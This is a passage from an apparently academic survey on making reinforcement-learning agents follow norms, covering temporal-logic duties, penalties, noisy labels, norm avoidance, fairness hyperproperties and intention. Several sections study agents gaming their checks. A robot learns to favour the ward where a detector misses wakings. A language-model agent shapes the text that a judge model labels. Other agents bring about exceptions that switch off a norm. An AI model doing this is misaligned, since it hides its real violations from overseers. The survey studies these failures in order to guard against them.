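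The designer now has to keep the total reward for a permitted cut equal to the penalty. If the penalty rises to 150 and the reward stays at 100, a permitted cut leaves the merchant with a net loss of 50. If two permissions cover the same cut and each gives a reward of 100, the merchant receives 200 against a penalty of 100, so the designer must merge the permissions into one formula with "or". *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) calls the design of rewards that balance obligations and permissions "full of pitfalls" and states the norms in a deontic logic instead.

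With deadlines, matching numbers are not enough. Suppose the hospital robot need not report a waking that a nurse has witnessed:

◇(woke ∧ (¬report U exit)): −100

◇(woke ∧ nurse ∧ (¬report U exit)): +100

On a larger ward, the robot wakes one patient in front of a nurse and another with no nurse present, then leaves without reporting either. Each formula becomes true once, at the exit, so the total is zero, although the robot should have reported the unwitnessed waking. The single formula ◇(woke ∧ ¬nurse ∧ (¬report U exit)) correctly detects the missing report. The exception therefore belongs in the condition when a duty depends on history, even though this takes more editing.

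### Gentle murder

A contrary-to-duty obligation specifies what an agent should do once it violates a rule, without making the violation legal as an exception would. In the classic example, J. W. Forrester's "gentle murder" of 1984, you ought not to kill, but if you do kill, you ought to kill gently. This is a problem for standard deontic logic, where an obligation extends to everything it logically implies. Killing gently implies killing, so a murderer who ought to kill gently also ought to kill.

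Governatori distinguishes duties of this kind from compensatory ones. A murderer who kills gently has made no amends, whereas under the Privacy Act a company that destroys the information does make amends, and its conduct counts as legal, though less than ideal.

In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues defined two standards of compliance for such cases. A run is fully compliant if it breaks no duty. It is weakly compliant if, for every duty it breaks, it obeys another duty that applies exactly when that breach occurs. They proved that each standard makes one of the duties redundant.

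Under full compliance, a contrary-to-duty obligation does not affect which runs pass. For example, a rule about how to kill makes no difference to somebody who never kills. A run that obeys every duty still passes without the contrary-to-duty obligation. Conversely, a run that obeys all the other duties obeys the primary duty, so the breach that would trigger the contrary-to-duty obligation never occurs and the run cannot violate it.

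Under weak compliance, the primary duty has no effect on which runs pass. A run that passes with both duties also passes without the primary one, because there is less to comply with. A run that passes without the primary duty must obey the contrary-to-duty obligation, because no further duty would make up for breaking it. That run still passes when the primary duty is restored, because even if it breaks that duty, it obeys the one that applies to the breach, which is all that weak compliance requires. For example, if one duty forbids murder and the other requires any murder to be gentle, weak compliance permits gentle murder.

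The result about weak compliance assumes that no other norm depends on the primary duty being in force. The Privacy Act does not meet this condition. If parliament deleted the ban on collecting personal information, everyone would have permission to collect it, so Section 3 would no longer forbid collecting medical information.

The formulas for the murder case show what is missing:

| Run | Full compliance: G(¬kill) | Weak compliance: G(kill → gentle) |
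|---|---|---|
| No killing | True | True |
| A gentle killing | False | True |
| A brutal killing | False | False |

Suppose the hospital forbids its robot to wake patients, in addition to requiring reports. Together, the two duties rank runs in three groups, from best to worst: nobody wakes, somebody wakes and the robot reports it, and somebody wakes and the robot doesn't report it. A single LTL formula sorts runs into only two groups, but two formulas can express the ranking, much as Alechina and colleagues use three for the Privacy Act. A learner that maximises the probability of satisfying just one formula, for full compliance, can't distinguish the two lower groups. Once somebody has woken, that probability is zero whatever the robot does, so a robot that uses reward to break ties will leave without reporting.

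### The pacifist merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tested this problem on the "pacifist" merchant, which must stay out of dangerous areas but, if it is in one, must negotiate by handing over its goods. The merchant has to cross one dangerous area to leave home, but it can avoid a second, which offers more reward. It behaves correctly if it hands over its goods in the first area and stays out of the second.

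The LTL specification fails under both standards. For full compliance, the algorithms produce a formula equivalent to G(¬at_danger), so the merchant can never leave its home area. For weak compliance, Neufeld and colleagues removed the ban and obtained:

G(at_danger → (¬empty ∧ X empty))

Under this formula, the merchant must have goods when it is in danger and none at the next step. The best path then leads through both dangerous areas. Meeting the bandits empty-handed is also a violation, so a merchant with nothing to give would have to collect something first.

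The normative supervisor produced the right behaviour in both areas. In the unavoidable area, it chose handing over the goods as the lesser evil, because fighting conflicts with one more norm.

The normative restraining bolt of 2024 gives each duty its own violation specification and penalty:

◇at_danger: −5

◇(at_danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload): −120

The action unload means handing over the goods. For one step under attack, the merchant's penalties total 5 if it unloads and 125 if it does not. If it stays out of danger, there is no penalty. Two penalties together can produce these three levels, but a single formula cannot. When Neufeld and colleagues forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, it behaved correctly in both areas, as it later did with an ordered bolt.

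The primary duty has the smaller penalty, so here too the penalty sizes do not show which duty comes first. If the trained merchant chose optimally, entering the avoidable area would have gained it less than 5 points, after subtracting what it would lose to the bandits there. If that route had enough extra ore, the merchant would go in and incur the penalty.

### Counting violations

Norm-guided learning, which gives an agent one Q-function for reward and another for violations, cannot make this distinction because it applies the same penalty to any step that breaks at least one norm. Neufeld (2024) trained the pacifist merchant with this method in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*. The merchant took the right route but fought the bandits in the unavoidable area. Every step in that area breaks the ban, so fighting and handing over the goods had equal violation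 values, and fighting earned more reward.

Neufeld considers graded penalties but objects that they bring back the problem of choosing magnitudes, whose effects are hard to predict in complex systems. Her alternative is to count. For each state and action, the program asks the theorem prover which duties are in force and how many of them the action leaves unfulfilled. Fighting leaves two unfulfilled, handing over the goods only one. The agent then chooses in three stages:

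1. It keeps the actions with the lowest expected discounted number of non-compliant steps.
2. Among these, it keeps the actions with the fewest violations now.
3. Among those, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

On a map with four dangerous areas, the merchant could avoid the second only by going through two others. It entered the second on purpose, because this meant fewer violations in total, and it now handed over its goods each time it was in danger.

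Counting violations also handles duties that an agent can fulfil in several ways. Suppose singing to the bandits counts as negotiating, as unloading does. The earlier supervisor blocked only actions it could prove were forbidden, so the designer had to turn the duty to negotiate into a duty to unload and a duty to sing. These duties conflicted because the agent can take only one action at a time. Neufeld's program checks whether "negotiate" follows from the chosen action, so singing and unloading each leave one violation and fighting leaves two.

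For a simple pair of duties at a single step, counting violations always gives the right order. A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only when the agent has broken the primary duty, so an agent that breaks the second duty has broken both. Not killing gives 0 violations, killing gently gives 1 and killing brutally gives 2, so nobody has to choose the numbers.

The order is less reliable across several steps or unrelated norms. The first stage counts non-compliant steps rather than violations, so an agent prefers breaking five norms at once (a discounted count of 1) to breaking one norm at each of two consecutive steps (1 + γ). Like the supervisor's score, the count doesn't reflect how serious each violation is. Neufeld suggests weighting violations in future work, but somebody would again have to choose the weights.

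The second stage also depends on exact ties. Fighting and handing over the goods had the same violation value in the merchant's game, where nothing happens by chance. If chance were involved, the learned values would usually differ slightly, and the agent would pick the higher one without comparing the counts. Treating values within a small tolerance as equal would fix this, but someone would have to choose the tolerance.

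Counting takes little time once the program has stored the results for every combination of relevant labels and actions in a table. Building this table took 484 milliseconds, and training for 3,000 episodes then took 21 milliseconds, compared with 4,542 milliseconds when the theorem prover ran at every step. The total time, including building the table, was 89 per cent shorter. The prover still receives only the current labels, so the method cannot handle duties with deadlines, such as the hospital robot's.

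### Penalties and the order of duties

The hospital robot's two duties can have separate penalties, w for waking a patient and c for leaving without reporting it. Suppose a detour around the ward wakes nobody but reduces the robot's reward by 1. The hospital wants the robot to take the detour when it is open, and otherwise to cross the ward and report any waking.

The detour is worth 9. As before, the robot reports wakings if c is above 1.11, and crossing the ward is then worth:

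V(cross) = 9.8 − 0.02c − 0.2w

The robot therefore takes the detour if w > 4 − 0.1c. Different penalties lead to different behaviour:

| w | c | Detour open | Detour closed and a patient wakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Takes the detour | Reports |
| 3 | 2 | Crosses the ward | Reports |
| 5 | 1 | Takes the detour | Leaves without reporting |
| 0 | 50 | Takes the detour | Reports |

With penalties of 3 and 2, the robot behaves as if weak compliance were enough. With penalties of 5 and 1, it respects the ban on waking patients but ignores the duty that follows a breach. The last row has no penalty for waking patients, yet the robot behaves exactly as the hospital wants. It avoids the ward only because one report in ten fails and the penalty for an unreported waking is high. If reports never failed, it would cross the ward again.

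So penalties reproduce the order of the duties when their values fit the map. If the detour cost 2 instead of 1, the threshold for w would rise to 9 − 0.1c, and a robot with penalties of 5 and 2 would go back to crossing the ward.

Ranking both norms above reward removes this dependence. The robot then takes the detour however much reward it loses, and if the detour is closed, it reports any patient it wakes. The order of the two norms makes no difference here, because a robot that wakes nobody has nothing to report. It matters when every route risks waking somebody. Suppose the robot must choose between a ward where it wakes somebody one time in ten but has no signal to send a report, and a ward where it wakes somebody one time in five but every report goes through. It chooses the first ward if the ban on waking patients ranks higher, and the second, where it is twice as likely to wake somebody,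 if the duty to report does.

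## Wrong labels and agents that exploit exceptions

So far we have assumed that the hospital knows exactly when its robot wakes a patient. A real robot would depend on a microphone, a camera or a program that interprets their output, and any of these can be wrong. Proofs about traces then apply to the recorded trace, which may differ from what happened on the ward. Even when the labels are accurate, an agent can bring about the exception that excuses it.

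### A detector that misses one waking in ten

Suppose the detector misses 10 per cent of wakings and gives no false alarms. The robot wakes a patient in 20 per cent of runs, so the label "woke" appears in 18 per cent of runs and is missing in another 2 per cent. In those 2 per cent, the automaton stays in "clear", and a robot that reports only when a duty is pending leaves without reporting the waking.

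| Policy | Recorded violations | Real violations |
|---|---|---|
| Never report | 18% | 20% |
| Always report | 1.8% | 2% |
| Report only when a duty is pending | 1.8% | 3.8% |

With a perfect detector, both figures in the last row were 2 per cent. The worse detector makes the robot look slightly better while its real violations almost double. Readers can also no longer tell from the log that always reporting is safer than reporting only pending duties. Counting more runs does not help, because every run has the same chance of a missing label. If the hospital allows violations in 5 per cent of runs and the robot's recorded rate reaches that limit, its real rate is 7 per cent.

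False alarms have the opposite effect, adding recorded violations that never happened. If the detector also reacts to 5 per cent of quiet crossings, the robot sends needless reports in 4 per cent of runs. One in ten of these reports fails, which adds 0.4 percentage points to the recorded violation rate.

A hospital that knows the miss rate can correct its figures. Dividing the recorded wakings by 0.9 gives the true 20 per cent. But the correction works only while the miss rate stays the same, and a learning robot can change it by going somewhere else. Suppose there is a second ward with loud ventilation, where the robot wakes somebody in 30 per cent of runs and the detector catches only half of the wakings. If the robot reports pending duties and the penalty for a recorded violation is c, the two wards are worth:

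V(first ward) = 10 − 0.18(1 + 0.1c)

V(second ward) = 10 − 0.15(1 + 0.1c)

The second ward is worth more for every c, and a larger penalty widens the gap. The recorded violation rate is 1.5 per cent in the second ward and 1.8 per cent in the first, but the real rate is 16.5 per cent in the second and 3.8 per cent in the first. A robot that ranks compliance above reward makes the same choice, because it also works from the recorded violations. The robot can do this without knowing that the detector exists, because it only has to learn that crossing the second ward leads to fewer penalties.

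The result changes if nurses check every training run and the penalty is based on real wakings, even though the robot still has only the detector. With c = 10, the first ward is then worth 9.44 and the second 8.70. In the second ward, the robot does best to report on every run because so many wakings go undetected. Accurate labels are therefore most valuable during training, where they determine what the robot learns to prefer.

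### Uncertain labels during a run

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, study this arrangement, with true rewards in training and unreliable labels for the agent. Each task is a reward machine, an automaton that issues rewards. Since the agent doesn't see the true labels, it has to estimate which state the automaton is in. They compare three methods:

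- Naive takes the most likely labels as true and updates the automaton as usual.
- Independent Belief Updating (IBU) keeps a probability for each automaton state and updates it at every step, as if errors at different steps were unrelated.
- Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM) trains a model to estimate the automaton's state from the whole history.

In one test, the agent drives along a road to collect a package and bring it home. If it runs a red light on the way, it receives a penalty when it gets home. Its only camera faces forward, so it cannot see the light when it reverses into the junction. The light is red less than half the time, so the Naive method assumes that no violation has occurred, and the agent using it learned to reverse through the junction, even on red. Like the robot in the noisy ward, it ended up where the labels were worst, although its penalties in training were accurate.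 Agents using IBU or TDM took the risk into account and waited for green.

IBU failed in a different test, in which a cleaning robot has three chores in a kitchen. Each chore is already done with probability 1/3, but the robot can't see which are done until it goes in. IBU counts the same uncertainty repeatedly, treating every step outside as a new chance that a chore is done. After t steps, it estimates the probability that a given chore is done as 1 − (2/3)ᵗ, which is 87 per cent after five steps. The robot wandered outside while this estimate rose, and never did the chores. Similarly, a camera that misclassifies a waking patient as asleep will probably do so in the next frame too, so ten frames are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

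TDM performed about as well as an agent with the true labels in all four test environments, whereas agents with a memory but no reward machine made little progress. Li and colleagues also prove that when an agent sees only part of its world, in some cases neither Naive nor IBU can arrive at the right probabilities, however good the labeller is. TDM always can in principle. However, a TDM model works for only one automaton, so each new rule needs new training data that includes the automaton's true states. The data may contain too few examples of rare transitions, and violations are often rare.

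### Sensors with known error rates

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* defines a noisy labelled MDP, in which the labelling function returns a probability for each proposition instead of a set of true ones. To calculate it, one needs the sensor's sensitivity (how often it detects a fact that is present), its specificity (how often it stays silent when the fact is absent) and how common the fact is. In the paper's example, an agent looks for coffee on a grid where 2 of 108 cells contain some, and both sensor rates are 99 per cent. By Bayes' rule:

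P(coffee | detection) = (0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

About a third of detections are false because cells without coffee are much more common. Labels for rare offences have the same problem. If a detector wrongly reports a forbidden act in 1 per cent of steps, an innocent run of 100 steps has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. An automaton that never leaves its "violated" state would then count most of these innocent runs as violations.

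The paper's method, Prob-IRM, is not given the task, so it learns the reward machine from noisy traces. For each run, it samples ten possible traces from the label probabilities. A logic-learning program then searches for a small automaton that fits these examples, but can leave an unlikely example unexplained for a penalty. While the agent acts, it updates its probabilities as IBU does.

In the main tests, only the sensor for the first step of a task was noisy (or both the coffee and mail sensors where the order did not matter). When detections were right 90 per cent of the time, Prob-IRM learned to fetch coffee, to fetch coffee and mail, and to visit four places in order. At 80 per cent, it still learned the first two tasks but did worse on the third. A similar learner that treated every label as correct did well on these tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

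Longer tasks are harder because the learner needs some runs without errors. With sensors that were 80 per cent accurate, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five. The chance that five such detections are all correct is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. Replacing probabilities with a simple cut-off is risky. In a coffee task with the same sensor accuracy, counting a label as true when its probability was above 0.7 worked, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every detection and the agent learned nothing.

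When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned automaton outperformed a correct handwritten one. At each step, the handwritten automaton added a little to the probability that the task was already finished, which could end the run too early. The learned automaton accumulated this probability more slowly. A correct rule may therefore need changes before it works with noisy sensors.

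Prob-IRM assumes that the agent knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded, for example because a human supervisor tells it. This assumption suits a coffee delivery better than a duty to report wakings, since a hospital that never hears of a waking cannot tell the robot that it failed.

### Labels from language models

A general-purpose model can also supply labels. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, pictures of the traffic-light test and asked for the colour of the cell the agent was in. On 100 recorded runs, its labels were nearly as useful as those of a network trained on the true labels. No agent learned from GPT-4o's labels, so the experiment does not test whether an agent would learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

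Labels are also needed for agents that are language models and act through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. Some labels are easy to compute. If the hospital's agent sends reports with a tool, a program can read the tool's name in the log, set the label "report" and check that it comes before "exit". Deciding whether the message tells the nurse which patient is awake requires judgement. If a second language model makes that judgement, the agent writes the text that determines its own label. Training with penalties then favours whatever wording the second model accepts, even if a nurse would not understand it. A label based on the nurse's confirmation is harder for the agent to influence.

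### Learning rules from demonstrations

A designer can have a program infer the rules from good behaviour instead of writing them. *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) describes a search for short temporal formulas that the observed agents violate less than an agent acting at random would. The comparison with random behaviour rules out empty norms such as "never walk through a wall", which even a random agent obeys. A second algorithm infers the weights of the norms from how the observed agents act when norms conflict.

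*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) notes that these earlier methods worked only in small domains, and proposes a simpler one. The learner watches other agents and records what they do in each state. If it has seen only one action in a state, it treats that action as obligatory there. If it has seen several, it treats them all as permitted. It treats all other actions in that state as forbidden. The learner then uses Q-learning to find the best policy within these limits.

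In the test, the learner had to find the shopping baskets in a simulated supermarket with a grid of 19 by 23 positions. The demonstrator was a Q-learning agent that had trained for 2,500 episodes with a penalty of 50 for each norm violation. From 1,000 demonstrations, the learner derived an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 positions that mattered. It then reached the baskets almost every time from the start of its own training, while an unrestricted Q-learner needed about 1,500 episodes to perform well. The alternative method, inferring a reward function from demonstrations, took about 50 hours.

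This comparison leaves out the work needed to produce the demonstrations. The demonstrator needed 2,500 training episodes, and its penalties came from norms that somebody had already programmed into the simulator. The 278 obligations also aren't really norms. The simulator checks twelve norms, all bans on things like shoplifting, collisions and blocking the exit, and none requires a shopper to turn left at a particular spot. The demonstrations came from one trained agent, so many of the obligations probably reflect its habits. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may just be the best one, and a "forbidden" action a poor one.

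This caution keeps the learner close to behaviour that somebody has already tried. Scheutz and Little say that the learner commits no violations if the demonstrators commit none and actions always succeed. That holds for norms about a single state and action, but not for the hospital's rule. A good demonstrator reports at the door after a waking and otherwise leaves at once. The learner therefore sees two actions in the same state, treats both as permitted and never reports. The product MDP would distinguish the two cases, but the designer must already know the rule to build it.

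Wrong labels can also erase an obligation. Suppose the detector gives a false alarm while the demonstrator, who knows that everybody is asleep, leaves without reporting. The learner then has an example of leaving at (door, pending), so it downgrades the duty to report to a permission. The algorithm never reverses this step, so one false alarm is enough to remove the duty permanently.

A second algorithm looks for more general rules. It compares runs at the places they have in common and records which facts changed from one such place to the next. Applied to two shopping trips with different lists, it produced the rules that a shopper must at some point have a basket, put something in it, pay and be at the exit. Rules like these could apply in a shop with a different layout, unlike an obligation to turn left at a particular spot. But they are weaker than the ban on shoplifting, because a shopper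 who walked out with the goods, came back and paid would satisfy them.

### Norm avoidance

Whereas the robot in the noisy ward benefits from false labels, Alcaraz describes agents that exploit true ones, like the π-NoCCHIO taxi that waited until evening so it could speed. In norm avoidance, the agent brings about the condition that switches off a norm, then does what the norm would have forbidden. A human example is adopting a dog during a COVID-19 lockdown because dog owners were allowed out for walks.

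Another of his examples is a tram that may exceed the speed limit only if it is behind schedule. The same speeding can then fall into three categories:

| What happens | Category |
|---|---|
| The tram is on time and speeds | Violation |
| Snow delays the tram, so it speeds to catch up | Legitimate exception |
| The tram waits for extra passengers, then speeds to catch up | Norm avoidance |

In the last two rows, the labels at the moment of speeding are the same, {late, speeding}, and a program that checks only those labels finds no violation in either case. But it matters why the tram was late and whether it had an alternative.

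The formal definition starts from an action that does not comply with a norm while an exception has defeated that norm. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance if at least one of two conditions is not met:

1. Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and no compliant path leads to one of the agent's goals.
2. The defeat occurred on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no other compliant path leaves the norm in force.

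To apply this in reinforcement learning, the agent learns separate Q-functions for violations, non-compliance and defeats of norms. It counts as responsible for a defeat if it chose an action that made the defeat more likely than some other available action would have. The Q-function for defeats ignores how long a norm stays defeated, because otherwise an agent could seem responsible just for taking a longer route after something else had defeated the norm.

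Alcaraz proposes three ways to choose an action. Each goes through a list of criteria in order and uses the next one only to break ties:

- Lex minimises violations, then non-compliance with norms whose defeat the agent is responsible for, and then maximises reward.
- Lex-C adds two criteria before reward. It maximises the number of goals reached, then minimises all non-compliance, even if the agent did not cause the exception.
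- Lex-O uses the same order as Lex-C but excuses non-compliance if the agent defeated the norm on the way to another goal that it could reach while complying.

### Testing the three methods

The tests use six small deterministic worlds. They differ in who defeats the norm, whether a compliant path to the goal exists, and whether the agent has a second goal it can reach only by defeating the norm. The "Reward only" column is for an agent that ignores norms.

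| Case | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An obstacle blocks a car, with no detour | Drive on the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The same, with a longer detour | Take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. An energy system may buy from the national grid only if it has drawn too little from a shared pool | Draw the right amount and do not buy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
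| 4. The same, but it draws less to leave energy for neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| 5. A tram could wait for passengers, then speed | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. The same, but serving a busy stop is a second goal | Wait, then shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total correct | | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Lex fails in the second case because the car did not cause the obstacle, so driving on the pavement counts neither as a violation nor as non-compliance for which the car is responsible. The car then takes the pavement because it is quicker and so earns more reward. In the fourth case, under both Lex and Lex-C, the system shares energy with the neighbours but does not buy any. Alcaraz thinks it should do both, but accepts that others may disagree. By the judgement of those who do, Lex-C gives the right answer in all six cases, so the choice between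 the two best methods depends on whether the system should also buy energy.

The tests show that the methods can produce the intended verdicts, but they provide little evidence of how well the methods would work elsewhere, because Alcaraz built the cases from the same three features that his methods take into account. Like Neufeld's count of violations, the methods rely on exact ties, which are rare when outcomes depend on chance. A tiny error in an agent's estimates could make it count as responsible for a defeat.

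### What the definition leaves undecided

The definition does not quite match the test cases. In the fourth case, the energy system itself defeats the norm by sharing with its neighbours, so the first condition is not met and buying energy counts as norm avoidance, yet the case treats buying as correct. In the first case, the ban on driving on the pavement is defeated by the obstacle rather than by a step the car takes towards another goal. The second condition is therefore not met, and driving on the pavement counts as norm avoidance although it is correct. The definition would classify both cases correctly if norm avoidance required that neither condition is met.

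The verdict also depends on what the designer lists as a goal. In the third and fourth cases, the energy system does the same two things: it draws less from the pool and then buys from the grid. The purchase counts as norm avoidance in one case and as correct in the other only because sharing with neighbours is on the list. An operator could therefore excuse an agent by adding a suitable goal.

The definition also doesn't mention the purpose of a norm. For example, given the earlier exception for wakings that a nurse has witnessed, the robot might wait to cross the ward until a nurse is there. If it then wakes a patient and leaves without reporting it, this is norm avoidance under either reading, because the robot brought about the exception and had a compliant alternative. But the hospital might well prefer a robot that waits, because the nurse knows about every such waking, whereas one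 report in ten fails.

Intentions are another difficulty, because the definition uses causes and alternatives as a substitute for them. Somebody who adopts a dog during a lockdown may simply want a dog. Alcaraz suggests studying intentions with symbolic methods and trying other definitions of responsibility, such as legal ones. He also notes that two agents could defeat each other's norms. Neither would then be responsible for the exception it uses, and all three methods would treat that exception like any other external cause.

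## Rules that a single labelled history cannot settle

Whether an agent has avoided a norm depends on why the exception arose and what else the agent could have done, and a trace records neither. Many written rules do not raise this problem. Traffic laws, parking rules and hospital procedures mostly concern observable conduct, such as stopping at a red light or sending a report before leaving. If the labels are correct, one trace is enough to decide whether the agent broke such a rule.

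Other rules, such as the hospital's 5 per cent limit on unreported wakings, apply to a policy as a whole. A single unreported waking breaks the duty to report but not the limit, because a robot within the limit also leaves a waking unreported now and then.

### Equal treatment

Suppose the robot also brings water to patients who ask for it. It cannot serve everybody, and the hospital requires it to treat private and public patients equally. Two robots produce the following traces, and each robot produces all of its own traces equally often:

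| Robot | Traces |
|---|---|
| Even-handed | {private}, {serve} |
| | {private}, ∅ |
| | {public}, {serve} |
| | {public}, ∅ |
| Biased | {private}, {serve} |
| | {public}, ∅ |

The even-handed robot serves half of each group, while the biased robot serves every private patient and no public ones. Every trace of the biased robot is also a trace of the even-handed robot, so if the even-handed robot satisfies a temporal formula on all its traces, the biased robot does too. No rule about single traces can therefore be satisfied by the first robot and violated by the second. The labels must record which group a patient belongs to, but further labels don't help if an even-handed robot could still produce all of the biased robot's traces.

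Equal treatment is a hyperproperty, a property of a set of traces. According to Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), Clarkson and Schneider coined the term in 2008. Many hyperproperties come from computer security. For example, checking that a program's public output does not reveal a secret requires comparing runs with different secrets.

HyperLTL, which *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) defines, extends LTL with "for every trace t" (∀t) and "for some trace u" (∃u). A strict version of equal treatment requires that patients with the same need get the same service:

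∀t ∀u: (urgent(t) ↔ urgent(u)) → G(serve(t) ↔ serve(u))

Here urgent(t) means that the label "urgent" holds at the start of trace t. The formula has the same form as a security requirement in Finkbeiner's survey, by which the same public input must always lead to the same output. The even-handed robot fails this test, because it serves some patients and not others with the same need. A weaker version requires only that whatever happens to a patient in one group can also happen to a patient in the other:

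∀t ∃u: (private(t) ↔ public(u)) ∧ G(serve(t) ↔ serve(u))

The even-handed robot passes and the biased one fails. But a robot that serves 99 per cent of private patients and 1 per cent of public patients also passes. To rule it out, the hospital has to compare probabilities:

P(serve | private) = P(serve | public)

This condition is called demographic parity. For a fixed policy, a program can easily check it by computing both probabilities from the model. Checking whether every possible policy satisfies such a condition is harder. Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, and Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*, developed logics that quantify over policies, and both groups proved that no algorithm can decide every formula. Ábrahám and colleagues showed that the problem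 becomes decidable for deterministic policies without memory. In the hospital's original model, this restriction would exclude the policy of reporting only when a duty is pending, so the designer would have to use the product MDP.

*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the formulas to ones that compare the probabilities of events. For example, a formula could compare the probabilities of reaching the same target from two starting points, such as a request from a private patient and one from a public patient. Once the policies are fixed, a program can compute each probability separately, without following pairs of runs side by side. The time to check such a formula often grows only as a power of the model's size.

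One of their examples is a trick for getting a fair coin flip from a biased coin. Somebody flips the coin twice, takes the first result if the two differ, and otherwise starts again. The result is exactly fair if the bias never changes. When the probability of heads can vary between 0.59 and 0.61 from flip to flip, running the program shows that the trick no longer always makes heads and tails equally likely, but that their probabilities never differ by more than 0.1. The worst case is about 0.52 against 0.48. A hospital would also need to choose a tolerance, since two groups of patients will rarely have exactly the same probability of service.

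### Fairness within one long run

If a single run contains many decisions, the designer can add a running count, and one trace can then break a fairness rule. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a website showing advertisements from two companies. The companies bid the same amount, so each should get about half the space. After a starting period, the first company's share must stay between 0.4 and 0.6, and in the long run it must approach 0.5. An automaton that tracks the share over 100 advertisements needs 5,151 states, one for each possible pair of totals. If the run has no fixed length, no finite automaton can keep an exact count.

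A rule about the count differs from a rule about probabilities because chance can make a fair policy break the count rule or a biased policy satisfy it. If the website chooses each advertisement by a fair coin flip, the share is outside the permitted range in 34 per cent of runs after ten advertisements, and in 3.5 per cent after 100.

To keep the count within the range, a shield must overrule some decisions. If the first company has had 40 of 100 advertisements, one more for its competitor would reduce its share to 40/101, so a simple shield forces the website to show the first company's advertisement next. Cano and colleagues instead overrule decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the share moves away from its target. *Fairness Shields* (2024) describes shields that keep every run fair over a fixed number of decisions. Overruling decisions for the sake of a count seems harmless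 for advertisements, but on the ward, whether a patient gets water could depend on who had asked before.

### Identical traces, different fault

Two robots in different hospitals each cross a ward, wake a patient, report it and leave. Both produce the trace ∅, {woke}, ∅, {report}, {exit}. A quiet detour was open in the first hospital but closed in the second. If both hospitals forbid their robots to wake patients unnecessarily, only the first robot is at fault.

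A label "detour_open" would distinguish the two traces, so more labels help when the designer has thought of the alternative in advance. But the robot might also have waited, moved more slowly or called a nurse, and whether it was at fault depends on how likely each of these was to wake somebody. The MDP already contains the available actions and the probabilities of their outcomes, so it is simpler to use a richer logic that refers to the whole model than to add a label for every alternative.

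Dimitrova and colleagues give the example of a car that enters the opposite lane while another car is approaching. Their formula is true if there are two policies that differ only in this action and an accident is more likely under the one that includes it. A true formula shows that the action can increase the risk, but not that a particular driver increased it, because neither policy has to be that driver's.

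Fault can also depend on what the agent knew. Suppose the detour was open in both hospitals, but only the first robot had received a message about it. In logics of knowledge, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every run that looks the same to the agent so far. Judging what an agent knew therefore requires comparing runs, and Finkbeiner notes that some extensions of HyperLTL can express this. The designer still has to specify what the agent observes.

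In a related distinction, Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the reasons the agent has favour it, and externally justified if the reasons that actually apply favour it. The second robot's crossing was justified internally but not externally. Internal justification may not excuse the robot if it never checked its messages, because negligence depends on what the agent should have known. That depends on the proper standard of care as well as on what the agent observed.

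### Evidence of intention

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure how far an agent's policy fits the intention to cause an event. They compare the probability of the event under that policy with the lowest and highest probabilities under any policy in a comparison set:

scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

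A quotient near 1 means the agent did almost everything it could to bring about the event. If the scope of agency is small, the agent had little influence, so the quotient is weak evidence. For a whole trace, the researchers average the scope over its states and give states with a larger scope more weight in the quotient.

They tested the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the driver's view. The car's quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, below the required 0.5. The program therefore varied the slipperiness, the pedestrian's caution and the visibility, and added similar runs that also ended in a collision. The researchers did this for three driving policies, starting from the same trace:

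| Policy | Runs analysed | Quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The verdicts differ because the policies would act differently in situations that did not occur in the original run, so no label on that run could have recorded the difference.

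Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that they lack information about the agent's beliefs and can claim only incomplete evidence of intention. Their measure also cannot separate an aim from a side effect. Suppose the hospital's detour is open and crossing the ward always wakes somebody. A robot that crosses to save time and one that crosses to wake patients both have a quotient of 1. An inspector could tell them apart by emptying the ward, since only the robot in a hurry would still have a reason to cross. But the method uses only runs that end in the event, so it would exclude this test.

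### Duties derived from the agent's options

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Alena Makarova and Houssam Abbas, uses a logic in which an agent's duties depend on its alternatives. The logic is called Expected Act Utilitarianism, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set out its definitions. It derives a duty in four steps:

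1. Unroll the MDP into a tree of all possible histories, and give each history a value, such as its discounted total reward.
2. Treat each action as the set of histories that remain possible after it.
3. Calculate the expected value of each action, assuming that the agent chooses the best available action from then on.
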